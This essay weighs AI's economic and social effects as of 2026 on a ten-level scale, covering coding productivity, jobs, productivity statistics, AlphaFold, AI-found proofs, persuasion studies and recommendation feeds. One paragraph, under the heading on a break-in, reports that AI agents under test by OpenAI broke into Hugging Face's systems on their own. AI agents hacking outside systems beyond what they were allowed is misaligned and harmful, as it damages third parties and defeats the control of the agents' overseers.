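The gain also had drawbacks. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers didn't reverse changes more often, which is reassuring, but the reversal rate doesn't reflect undiscovered defects.

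This company was keen on AI and put no limit on how much its developers used it, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. A bank that still depends on forty-year-old software would probably gain less than a young technology company.

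In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens after code is written, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. They also chose pairs who had been about equally active on the day of adoption and over the previous twelve weeks, so that people who adopted AI at the start of a busy project didn't make the tool look more effective than it was.

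The tools came in three generations. The first completes a line as the developer types, the second writes and edits code alongside the developer, and the third works alone on an assigned task. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
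| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The seventeenfold increase in code that Mollick mentioned probably comes from the first row. The increase is real, but the same developers released only 30% more software.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains at each stage, such as checking code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more of one would be useless without more of the other.

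A simplified version of their model shows how strong a limit this is. Let X be the work arriving from the previous stage and H the human effort at this one, set both to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity). An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, so the output of the stage is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI doubles X while H stays the same, Y rises by only 21%. Even if AI made X infinite, Y would rise by only 26%. The increase in Y shrinks again at the next stage. AI can exceed this limit by also taking over some of the human work, which the second and third generations of tools have started to do.

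Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, and found that the number of new apps had grown in most of them since mid-2025, sharply in two. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

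The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit. For example, a small program that saves an accounts department two days a month would not appear in an app store. The study's estimates also come from matching rather than a randomized experiment, so adopters may have differed from other developers in ways the records don't show.

The evidence is thinner for other kinds of work. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) describes Census data in which about 10% of workers said AI had saved them no time, and 3% said it had made their work take longer. These are impressions, and people often misjudge how long a task would have taken without help. Programming is the occupation where AI is most advanced, as Demirer and colleagues point out, so nurses and lawyers may not soon see gains of the same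 size.

### Company earnings

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among those who used AI in their work, 80% said it had improved their own productivity. Only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier.

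That share stayed flat while companies used AI more. Among respondents at organisations using AI, the proportion who said they were expanding it across the business rose from 38% to 44%. At organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. The proportion of all respondents who called AI's impact significant and attributed at least 5% of earnings to it also stayed flat, at about 6%.

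The 37% figure could overstate or understate AI's effect. It includes any company where AI added even a tenth of a percent to earnings, and it relies on the opinions of respondents who can't know what their companies would have earned without AI. The effect could also be growing while the share stays flat, if the same companies are gaining more each year. Some respondents who saw no effect on overall earnings reported lower costs or higher revenue in particular departments.

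Earnings can also be a poor guide to AI's effect on society. If every accounting firm in a city becomes 20% more efficient and competition forces them all to cut their prices, their profits may not change, but their customers are better off. Companies' gains can also exceed the economy's. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said that their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI. Each company saves money, but a software seller loses a sale, so adding up the savings would overstate the benefit to the economy.

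The survey is perhaps most useful as a check on forecasts about staffing. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, this was about double the share who now report a reduction, which implies a figure of roughly 16%. Even so, the share expecting a reduction in the coming year rose to 39% in 2026. Respondents may be right this time, since AI agents have improved, but the earlier overestimate is a reason to discount the new figure.

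### Jobs

Few employers report dismissing people because of AI. The figure was 2% in the Census Bureau's February survey and 4% among service firms in the New York Fed's August survey. The national figures don't suggest mass displacement either. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 86,000, but the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*.

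Totals like these can hide a large change in a small group, and there is some evidence of one. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other businesses. Their sample includes 3.5 to 5 million workers each month and extends to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with.

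They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the same calculation gave 15%. Older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

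Companies seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed those they had. That fits the low numbers in layoff surveys, because a 22-year-old who never gets a first job as a programmer won't appear in any count of people who lost work to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on what people ask Claude to do to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps people do them. The decline in employment among young workers is concentrated in the first group. Young workers in the second group didn't see the same decline, and workers over 40 did slightly better where AI was used more to help. This difference makes AI a more plausible cause, because high interest rates, a popular alternative explanation for the weak market in technology jobs, wouldn't obviously produce it.

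There is also considerable evidence against AI as the cause. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT existed, especially during the pandemic. Education matters even more. Before adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to about 9 points. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points with a standard error of 5.7, which is compatible with no effect.

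If companies cut back on hiring graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, adjusting for education is correct, and much of the 19% was not caused by AI. But if AI is best at the kind of textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

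Iscenko and Millet (2026) go further and call the diagnosis flawed. They don't think AI is the most plausible explanation for the 16% decline reported in an earlier version of the study. The gap has grown since that version, long after interest rates peaked, which is some evidence that AI is a cause. But the payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is larger in it than in national surveys.

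Results from other studies vary. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, cites similar declines in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so a decline that began much earlier in 2022 would need another cause. The title of Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the field as "in the first inning", which seems fair.

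Even if AI caused the entire gap, the number of jobs lost would be modest. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. A 21-point shortfall in that group is therefore less than about 1.2% of the jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). The true loss would be smaller if some of these people found work in other occupations. The shortfall may still be serious for new computing graduates, and it could matter more to society if having fewer beginners now leads to a shortage of experienced workers in the 2030s.

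### National output

If AI were already making the whole economy more efficient, output per hour of work should be rising faster. It has been rising fairly fast in the United States. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports preliminary official figures for July to September, when productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% and was 2.1% higher than a year before. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

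The difference of 0.7 points a year adds up to nearly 5% more output per hour by late 2026. If nothing else held productivity back, this would be a generous upper limit on AI's contribution. ChatGPT didn't exist for the first three years of the period, and those years included a pandemic that closed restaurants and moved much office work home.

The timing of productivity growth isn't clear evidence of an AI effect either. CME Group's summary of the US figures available in early 2026 puts productivity growth at 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. Growth was 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026 and 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. Companies' use of AI increased throughout, yet productivity growth fell, rose and fell again. Changes of this size could easily hide a small contribution from AI.

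Revisions are another source of error. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) raised the productivity growth rate since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, partly because it had lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Its output figures up to the third quarter of 2025 stayed the same. Dividing the same output by fewer hours gives higher productivity, regardless of how AI is used.

The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) is more hopeful. It puts the underlying trend in early 2026 at 2.5% a year, the strongest since the 1997–2005 revival, and reports early signs of benefit from AI at a few large companies outside the technology industry. But it describes adoption as limited, and gains at a few companies can't have moved the national average very far.

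GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) suggests that recent productivity growth "has more to do with math" than with workers using AI. Companies have been spending heavily on data centres, which adds to output but takes little labour, while total employment has hardly grown. Output per hour therefore rises even if no office worker has become faster.

Building a data centre can raise measured productivity before anyone uses it. Suppose an economy produces $100,000 worth of goods in 1,000 hours of work, or $100 an hour. A company then spends $3,000 on a data centre, which takes another 10 hours of work to build, and everything for it is made domestically. Output is now $103,000 in 1,010 hours, or about $102 an hour, a rise of 2%.

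If the company instead imports $2,000 worth of chips for the data centre, statisticians subtract their value, because gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces itself. Output rises by $1,000 to $101,000, and productivity is $100 an hour, the same as before. Quoting AI spending as a share of GDP growth without subtracting imported equipment therefore overstates AI's contribution.

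In either case, the spending is an input. Companies spend the money in the hope of a later benefit, and it would add the same amount to this year's GDP if the data centre were never used. The benefit comes, possibly years later, when customers use the machines to produce things they couldn't produce before, or to produce existing things with less work. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, is therefore a better test than output per hour, since buying more equipment isn't enough to raise it.

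RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. The productivity figure of 3.6% came out before this revision, so it will probably be revised upward too. A Japanese-language report on HeadTopics (2026) links the GDP revision mainly to AI-related consumer spending and investment. It says that capital investment grew at a rate of 21.8%, its third straight quarter of double-digit growth. It also says that wealthy households contributed most to the rise in consumption, after a rising stock market had made them richer.

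Some of that growth therefore depends on expectations about AI. Companies build because they expect customers, and shareholders spend more because they think the companies are worth more. According to the same report, an AI-led fall in share prices had since begun, and economists thought investment might slow as investors looked more closely at what AI companies were worth. If the expectations are wrong, both kinds of spending can fall. The building boom is still a change that AI has caused, and people who live beside a new data centre may notice it.

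The Tribune also reports that workers' share of economic output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share had been declining for years before generative AI existed, so the new low alone isn't good evidence that AI has had an effect. AI could still be contributing by letting companies produce more without hiring.

### Levels 7, 8 and 9

On the low threshold, level 7, AI has probably already had more than a little effect. It has changed how programmers work, about two-fifths of American workers were using it for their jobs by late 2025, and it may have made starting a career harder for some graduates. A sceptic could reply that researchers have firmly tied only the change for programmers to AI, and that better tools for a single profession belong at level 6. That view isn't absurd, but it gives very little weight to how many other people have chosen to use AI.

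On this evidence, AI hasn't crossed the middle threshold to level 8, where cars and the internet are. The clearest gains are in one occupation, and most of them are lost before the software reaches a user. The possible job losses affect around 1% of a payroll sample, most managers see no effect of AI on their company's earnings, and national productivity growth can be explained without AI. None of these effects is close to level 9. Effects missing from the accounts could raise AI's score, but they would have to be very large to raise it a whole level.

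These measurements might justify lowering the illustrative chance that AI is still below level 7 from 30% to 20%. They don't justify lowering the 95% chance that it is still below level 8.

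## Effects that economic statistics miss

National accounts record what people buy and sell, so they can miss a technology whose main effect is outside the market. Nuclear weapons add little to output beyond the cost of building and guarding them, yet Silver puts them at level 9. In a passage Zvi quotes, Silver admits that someone living in a superpower might not notice their effect on daily life, but he ranks them this high "in expected-value terms" because of the destruction they could cause.

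Applying this reasoning to AI would settle the question too easily. An expected effect is the size of an effect multiplied by its probability. If an effect at level 10 counts as 10^10 units, a 1% chance of it is worth 10^8 units, which is level 8. Anyone who gave AI a 1% chance of reaching level 10 would have to rate it at least an 8 today, even if it had done nothing so far. Because the question is about what AI will have done by 2100, it makes more sense to count only people's responses to a danger that never arrives, such as the way governments reorganised their armies and alliances around nuclear weapons.

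AI has already had some effects that barely show up in output figures. How much each one matters depends on what changed, whether the change would have happened without AI, and how many people it affects.

### Protein structures

A protein is a long chain of small molecules, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Biologists used to find these shapes through slow and expensive experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts them, and in July 2021 a free database gave researchers access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions. The database has since grown to 200 million. Fortune (2025) describes AlphaFold and its successors as almost as basic to biochemistry as microscopes and petri dishes.

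Biologists probably could not have got these protein structures soon without AI. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports that, before AlphaFold, researchers had determined by experiment the structures of only about 8% of the proteins in Swiss-Prot, a standard catalogue.

It is less clear how much more science has resulted. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) linked 550,000 publications and almost two million researchers to AlphaFold 2. Those figures include indirect links and measure reach, as a chatbot's weekly user count does. Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 200,000 papers that used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. That is closer to a measure of real use, but the company is counting the influence of its own product.

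Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, tested whether AlphaFold changed what scientists study. They compared proteins whose structures were unknown before AlphaFold with those whose structures experimenters had already determined. If AlphaFold's predictions removed an obstacle, research on the first group should have grown faster, and it did. Publications about those proteins, excluding papers on structure itself, rose by 16 to 25% relative to the second group, and by more than 35% by 2024.

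This is good evidence that AlphaFold changed the direction of research, but a relative increase doesn't prove that the total amount of research grew. Suppose each group starts with 100 papers a year, and scientists move ten papers' worth of effort from the solved proteins to the unsolved ones. The unsolved group now has 110 papers and the solved group has 90, a relative increase of 22%, but the total is still 200.

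Hill and Stein also found that the rate at which laboratories determine structures by experiment has hardly changed. Google DeepMind cites a figure from Innovation Growth Lab that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new experimental structures. These findings can both be true, because the most productive laboratories may be the quickest to adopt a new tool and would then submit more structures than the rest even if the tool didn't help them. Innovation Growth Lab measured associations and calls its findings inconclusive, so the overall rate is the better guide to AlphaFold's effect on experiments.

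Silver's level 6 is for inventions that disrupt their own field and have some effects beyond it. AlphaFold fits this well. To rate much higher, it would have to affect the general public, most likely through medicines, and Fortune still describes faster drug development as a promise.

### Mathematics

AI changed mathematics faster than it changed biology. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first time a language model had resolved a fairly famous problem. Six months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying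 to prove it since 1859.

Outsiders have checked some of these results much more thoroughly than others, and the Riemann proof most thoroughly of all. Alpöge wrote its 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. That check doesn't establish that the code proves the right theorem. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean and its main library report that they checked this too, using two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the library's existing statement of the hypothesis. They also ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, and say they have "full confidence" in it.

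The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to a Chinese-language report on unwire.hk (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing isn't evidence of a flaw.

In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution and that the paper describes something else. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result about the same equations, but they had not yet released a numerical certificate that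 their proof depends on, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists that OpenAI convened accepted the proof on 10 November. The committee has published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written argument, which its members "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

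The largest batch of AI-written mathematics has had the least checking. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, chosen from about 4,000 problems that it had given to an unreleased model. The panel of mathematicians it consulted had not endorsed the findings (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). A day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised another 14 (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). Nobody could have read all 722 closely in a day, so the small number of withdrawals doesn't show that the rest are correct.

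Without AI, some results would have taken mathematicians much longer than others. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050, which suggests AI brought the proof forward by decades. But Alessandro Maria Masullo had been showing colleagues a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, for months before Alpöge's announcement. If his proof holds up, AI brought the answer forward by very little. Similarly, Scientific American quotes experts who say that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without proper credit.

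AI has already changed mathematicians' work considerably. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a rush to solve it with AI, and that mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

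The 2026 results are much stronger evidence of AI's abilities than of its effects on society, and few people outside mathematics have been affected yet. Mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, and engineers were already using the Navier–Stokes equations. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, calls the Yang–Mills proof an important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. One of OpenAI's October results could have practical uses, because it disproves a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. However, an algorithm that beats such a limit in theory can still be too slow to use.

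### A break-in and a laboratory trial

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company through which developers share AI models. The agents carried out the attack themselves, so it clearly would not have happened without AI, and it led OpenAI to pause some of its training later. But people often break into companies' systems, and most of the public lost nothing in this case. If similar agents shut down hospitals or a power grid, AI's score would rise quickly, but GDP would still include little more than the spending on repairs.

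Many researchers fear that AI could do the most harm in biology, by helping untrained people make dangerous organisms. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and let half use language models as well as the internet. About 5% of those with AI finished the core series, compared with about 7% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

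So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models were more than a year older than the ones that produced the Riemann proof. The result is still a useful caution against inferring a model's effects from its abilities, because a model that answers hard questions about biology may not do much for someone with no laboratory experience.

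### Persuasion

If AI could reliably change people's minds, it might alter elections and laws without affecting economic output. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI persuades better than skilled people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

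Hackenburg and colleagues found that ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points compared with the control group. Competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and doing about eight hours of paid research. AI moved opinions by about 14 points. After the debaters practised against the same AI and saw what it would have written in their place, they reached 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be chance.

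The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly human speed and length, it was only about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Conversations that contained more checkable claims persuaded people more, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

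In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects are large, and random assignment makes it very likely that the conversations caused them, but they faded over the following months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

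The effect on a whole country also depends on how many people have such conversations. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters to type to its AI for 15 minutes. If each of them moves by 12.9 points, average opinion moves by about 0.26 points, and only about 0.04 points remain after some months. The initial shift could decide a very close vote held the next day, but hardly anything else. The participants were paid to stay in the conversation, unlike voters, and an opposing campaign could use AI too.

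However, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without being paid to. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase any effect on their views. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research. It matters more for AI's effect on society by 2100 than whether AI can beat a debating champion.

### Schools, companions and war

Teachers and parents have probably noticed AI more than economists have. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those with only their books and notes. In an exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. A second version, which gave hints instead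 of answers, raised practice scores even more and did not significantly lower exam scores.

AI therefore affects how pupils learn, and whether it helps or harms learning depends on how the software is set up. The experiment covered only a few lessons in one subject. If millions of children did their homework with the harmful kind of chatbot for ten years, the loss could be much larger, but it would take about a decade to show up in wages.

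Companionship is even harder to measure. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey by the American charity Common Sense Media, found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and that about half used one at least a few times a month. The 72% includes teenagers who confide in a companion every night and teenagers who only tried one out of curiosity, which matters much less. In a four-week trial with 981 adults, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that people who used a chatbot more ended up lonelier. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

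In war, the effect is concentrated on far fewer people and can be fatal. Kateryna Bondar (2025) studied Ukraine's autonomous weapons for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. She estimated that drones which steer themselves over the last stretch hit their targets 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones guided by a pilot throughout. Jamming the radio link no longer stops the self-steering drones. Nobody measured these rates in a controlled test, and both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which defeat jamming without any AI. Even so, a several-fold improvement in a cheap weapon matters a good deal to the soldiers it targets, and economic output measures this very poorly.

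Survey respondents report a larger effect from AI than any of these studies found. In a 2024 Ipsos survey across 32 countries, which CFG cites, 50% of respondents said that products using AI had profoundly changed their lives in the previous three to five years. Taken literally, that would put AI well into level 7. But CFG also reports that only 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT by February 2024. Unless Americans were far behind everyone else, many of those who said yes must have been thinking of other kinds of AI, or of nothing specific.

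### If recommendation algorithms are AI

One such effect may come from recommendation systems, the software that decides which posts, videos and products people see. These systems learn from past behaviour to predict what each user will click on or watch, which makes them AI by most textbook definitions, and billions of people used them long before ChatGPT. Since social media is a high 7 on Silver's scale, some people conclude that AI passed the low threshold years ago, and that others dispute this only because they have forgotten that "AI" includes recommendation systems.

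That conclusion attributes the whole effect of social media to AI, including the parts that would exist without AI, such as phones, cameras and the wish to know what one's friends are doing. How much this matters depends on AI's share of the effect. If social media is at 7.8 and AI ranking is responsible for half of its effect, ranking alone is at 7.5. If ranking is responsible for a tenth, it is at 6.8, level with the VCR and below the low threshold.

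Experiments that change people's feeds give some idea of how much of social media's effect comes from ranking algorithms. For three months around the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

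Later experiments on X found larger effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) moved some users from a chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks, and those users' opinions on several current issues became more conservative. Moving other users in the opposite direction had no comparable effect, apparently because they kept following accounts that the ranked feed had led them to follow. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered X feeds to show fewer or more posts expressing hostility to political opponents. Over ten days, this changed users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

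The asymmetry that Gauthier and colleagues found is a reason to be careful with the earlier result. If a ranked feed affects users in the first months and the effect lasts, switching the feed off years later will show nothing, however large the effect was. These experiments also change the feeds of only a few people. Newspapers, politicians and advertisers still write for the algorithm, and a user with a chronological feed still reads what they write. An experiment on individuals can't detect how the algorithm changes what gets written, which might be its largest effect.

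On this evidence, ranking could account for a tenth of social media's effect or for most of it. Ranking clearly affects how people spend their time, but its effect on what they believe is smaller or harder to find. Someone who counts recommendation systems as AI, along with web search, translation, and spam and fraud filters, can reasonably say that AI had passed level 7 before 2020. The illustrative 20% chance that AI is still below that level might then fall to about 5%.

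The wider definition helps AI much less in reaching the middle threshold, because even social media as a whole falls short of level 8. To reach that level, AI would need credit for a large part of the internet, most of which worked before anyone added machine learning to it.

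## Whether progress could stall or prove too costly

Whether AI reaches level 8 by 2100 depends partly on whether it keeps improving and whether people can afford to use it. Some sceptics think that AI is near the top of an S-curve, or that developers will run out of data, electricity or money. Others think AI will never be reliable enough to work without supervision. Humans could also remain cheaper than AI for most jobs, which is Aaronson and Barak's cost version of AI-Fizzle.

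### Why progress might slow

A technology follows an S-curve if it improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit. Airliners became much faster between the 1930s and the 1960s, but apart from Concorde they have hardly sped up since, mainly because flying faster burns too much fuel.

AI progress could level off in the same way if each gain costs more than the one before. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI has progressed faster lately, but that each unit of progress has taken more research spending. They conclude that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find.

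Spending on AI training can't grow quickly forever. Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to train and the cost triples every year. After ten years, it would be $59 trillion, roughly half of what the world produces in a year. Electricity imposes a similar limit, because every extra chip needs power and power stations take years to build. At some point, progress will have to come mostly from better chips and methods. But AI's effect on society depends on how capable it is by then, which this arithmetic doesn't show.

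METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, according to findings quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The finding also covers only a very small part of the time left until 2100.

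AI companies could run out of money before they run out of data. In his predictions for 2026, Marcus called the industry's economics dubious and noted that few AI companies other than Nvidia were making a profit. But Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026. Revenue could still fall short of costs, and investors may lose patience before the gap closes. But a crash would have to keep capital away for decades to hold AI back until 2100.

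### What the capability measures show

Scores on a single test can trace out an S-curve even when ability is rising steadily. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates the ability of AI models with a formula from educational testing. Without its error term, the formula is

logit(s) = a(θ − d),

where s is a model's score as a proportion, θ is its ability, d is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The logit of s is ln(s/(1 − s)). If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models that are one, two and three units better score 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 7, although ability has risen by the same amount each time. A model that has almost topped out on one test may therefore still be improving quickly.

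Developers have exhausted some hard tests quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

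High scores can also mean that a model saw the questions during training, which is called contamination. Zhu checked nine older benchmarks and found that results on six were different for newer models, in a way that contamination would explain. Contamination is a less plausible explanation for the 2026 proofs of open problems in mathematics, because the training data could not have included the answers, although it did include the ideas in recent papers.

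Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can keep rising after models reach the top score on any one of them. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). There is no sign of a slowdown in either figure.

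Identifying an S-curve requires knowing how far apart successive models are, as well as which is better, and these distances depend on the choice of benchmarks. Zhu removed the six suspect benchmarks from a similar scale and found that the ranking of 496 models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated yearly fall in AI prices, which depended on the distances, shrank by more than half in one version of the calculation. The index is therefore good evidence that the models of 2026 are better than those of 2025, but weaker evidence that the improvement was as large as the previous year's.

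METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes with a given probability. At an 80% success rate, the best horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to the futurist Ramez Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026).

The time-horizon measure has nearly reached its ceiling. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos Preview had already reached about 16 hours at a 50% success rate. To estimate longer horizons, some forecasters use a rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's index. At 14 points a year, horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(14/5), or about seven, each year. But this estimate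 extrapolates from one measure to another without directly measuring newer models' time horizons.

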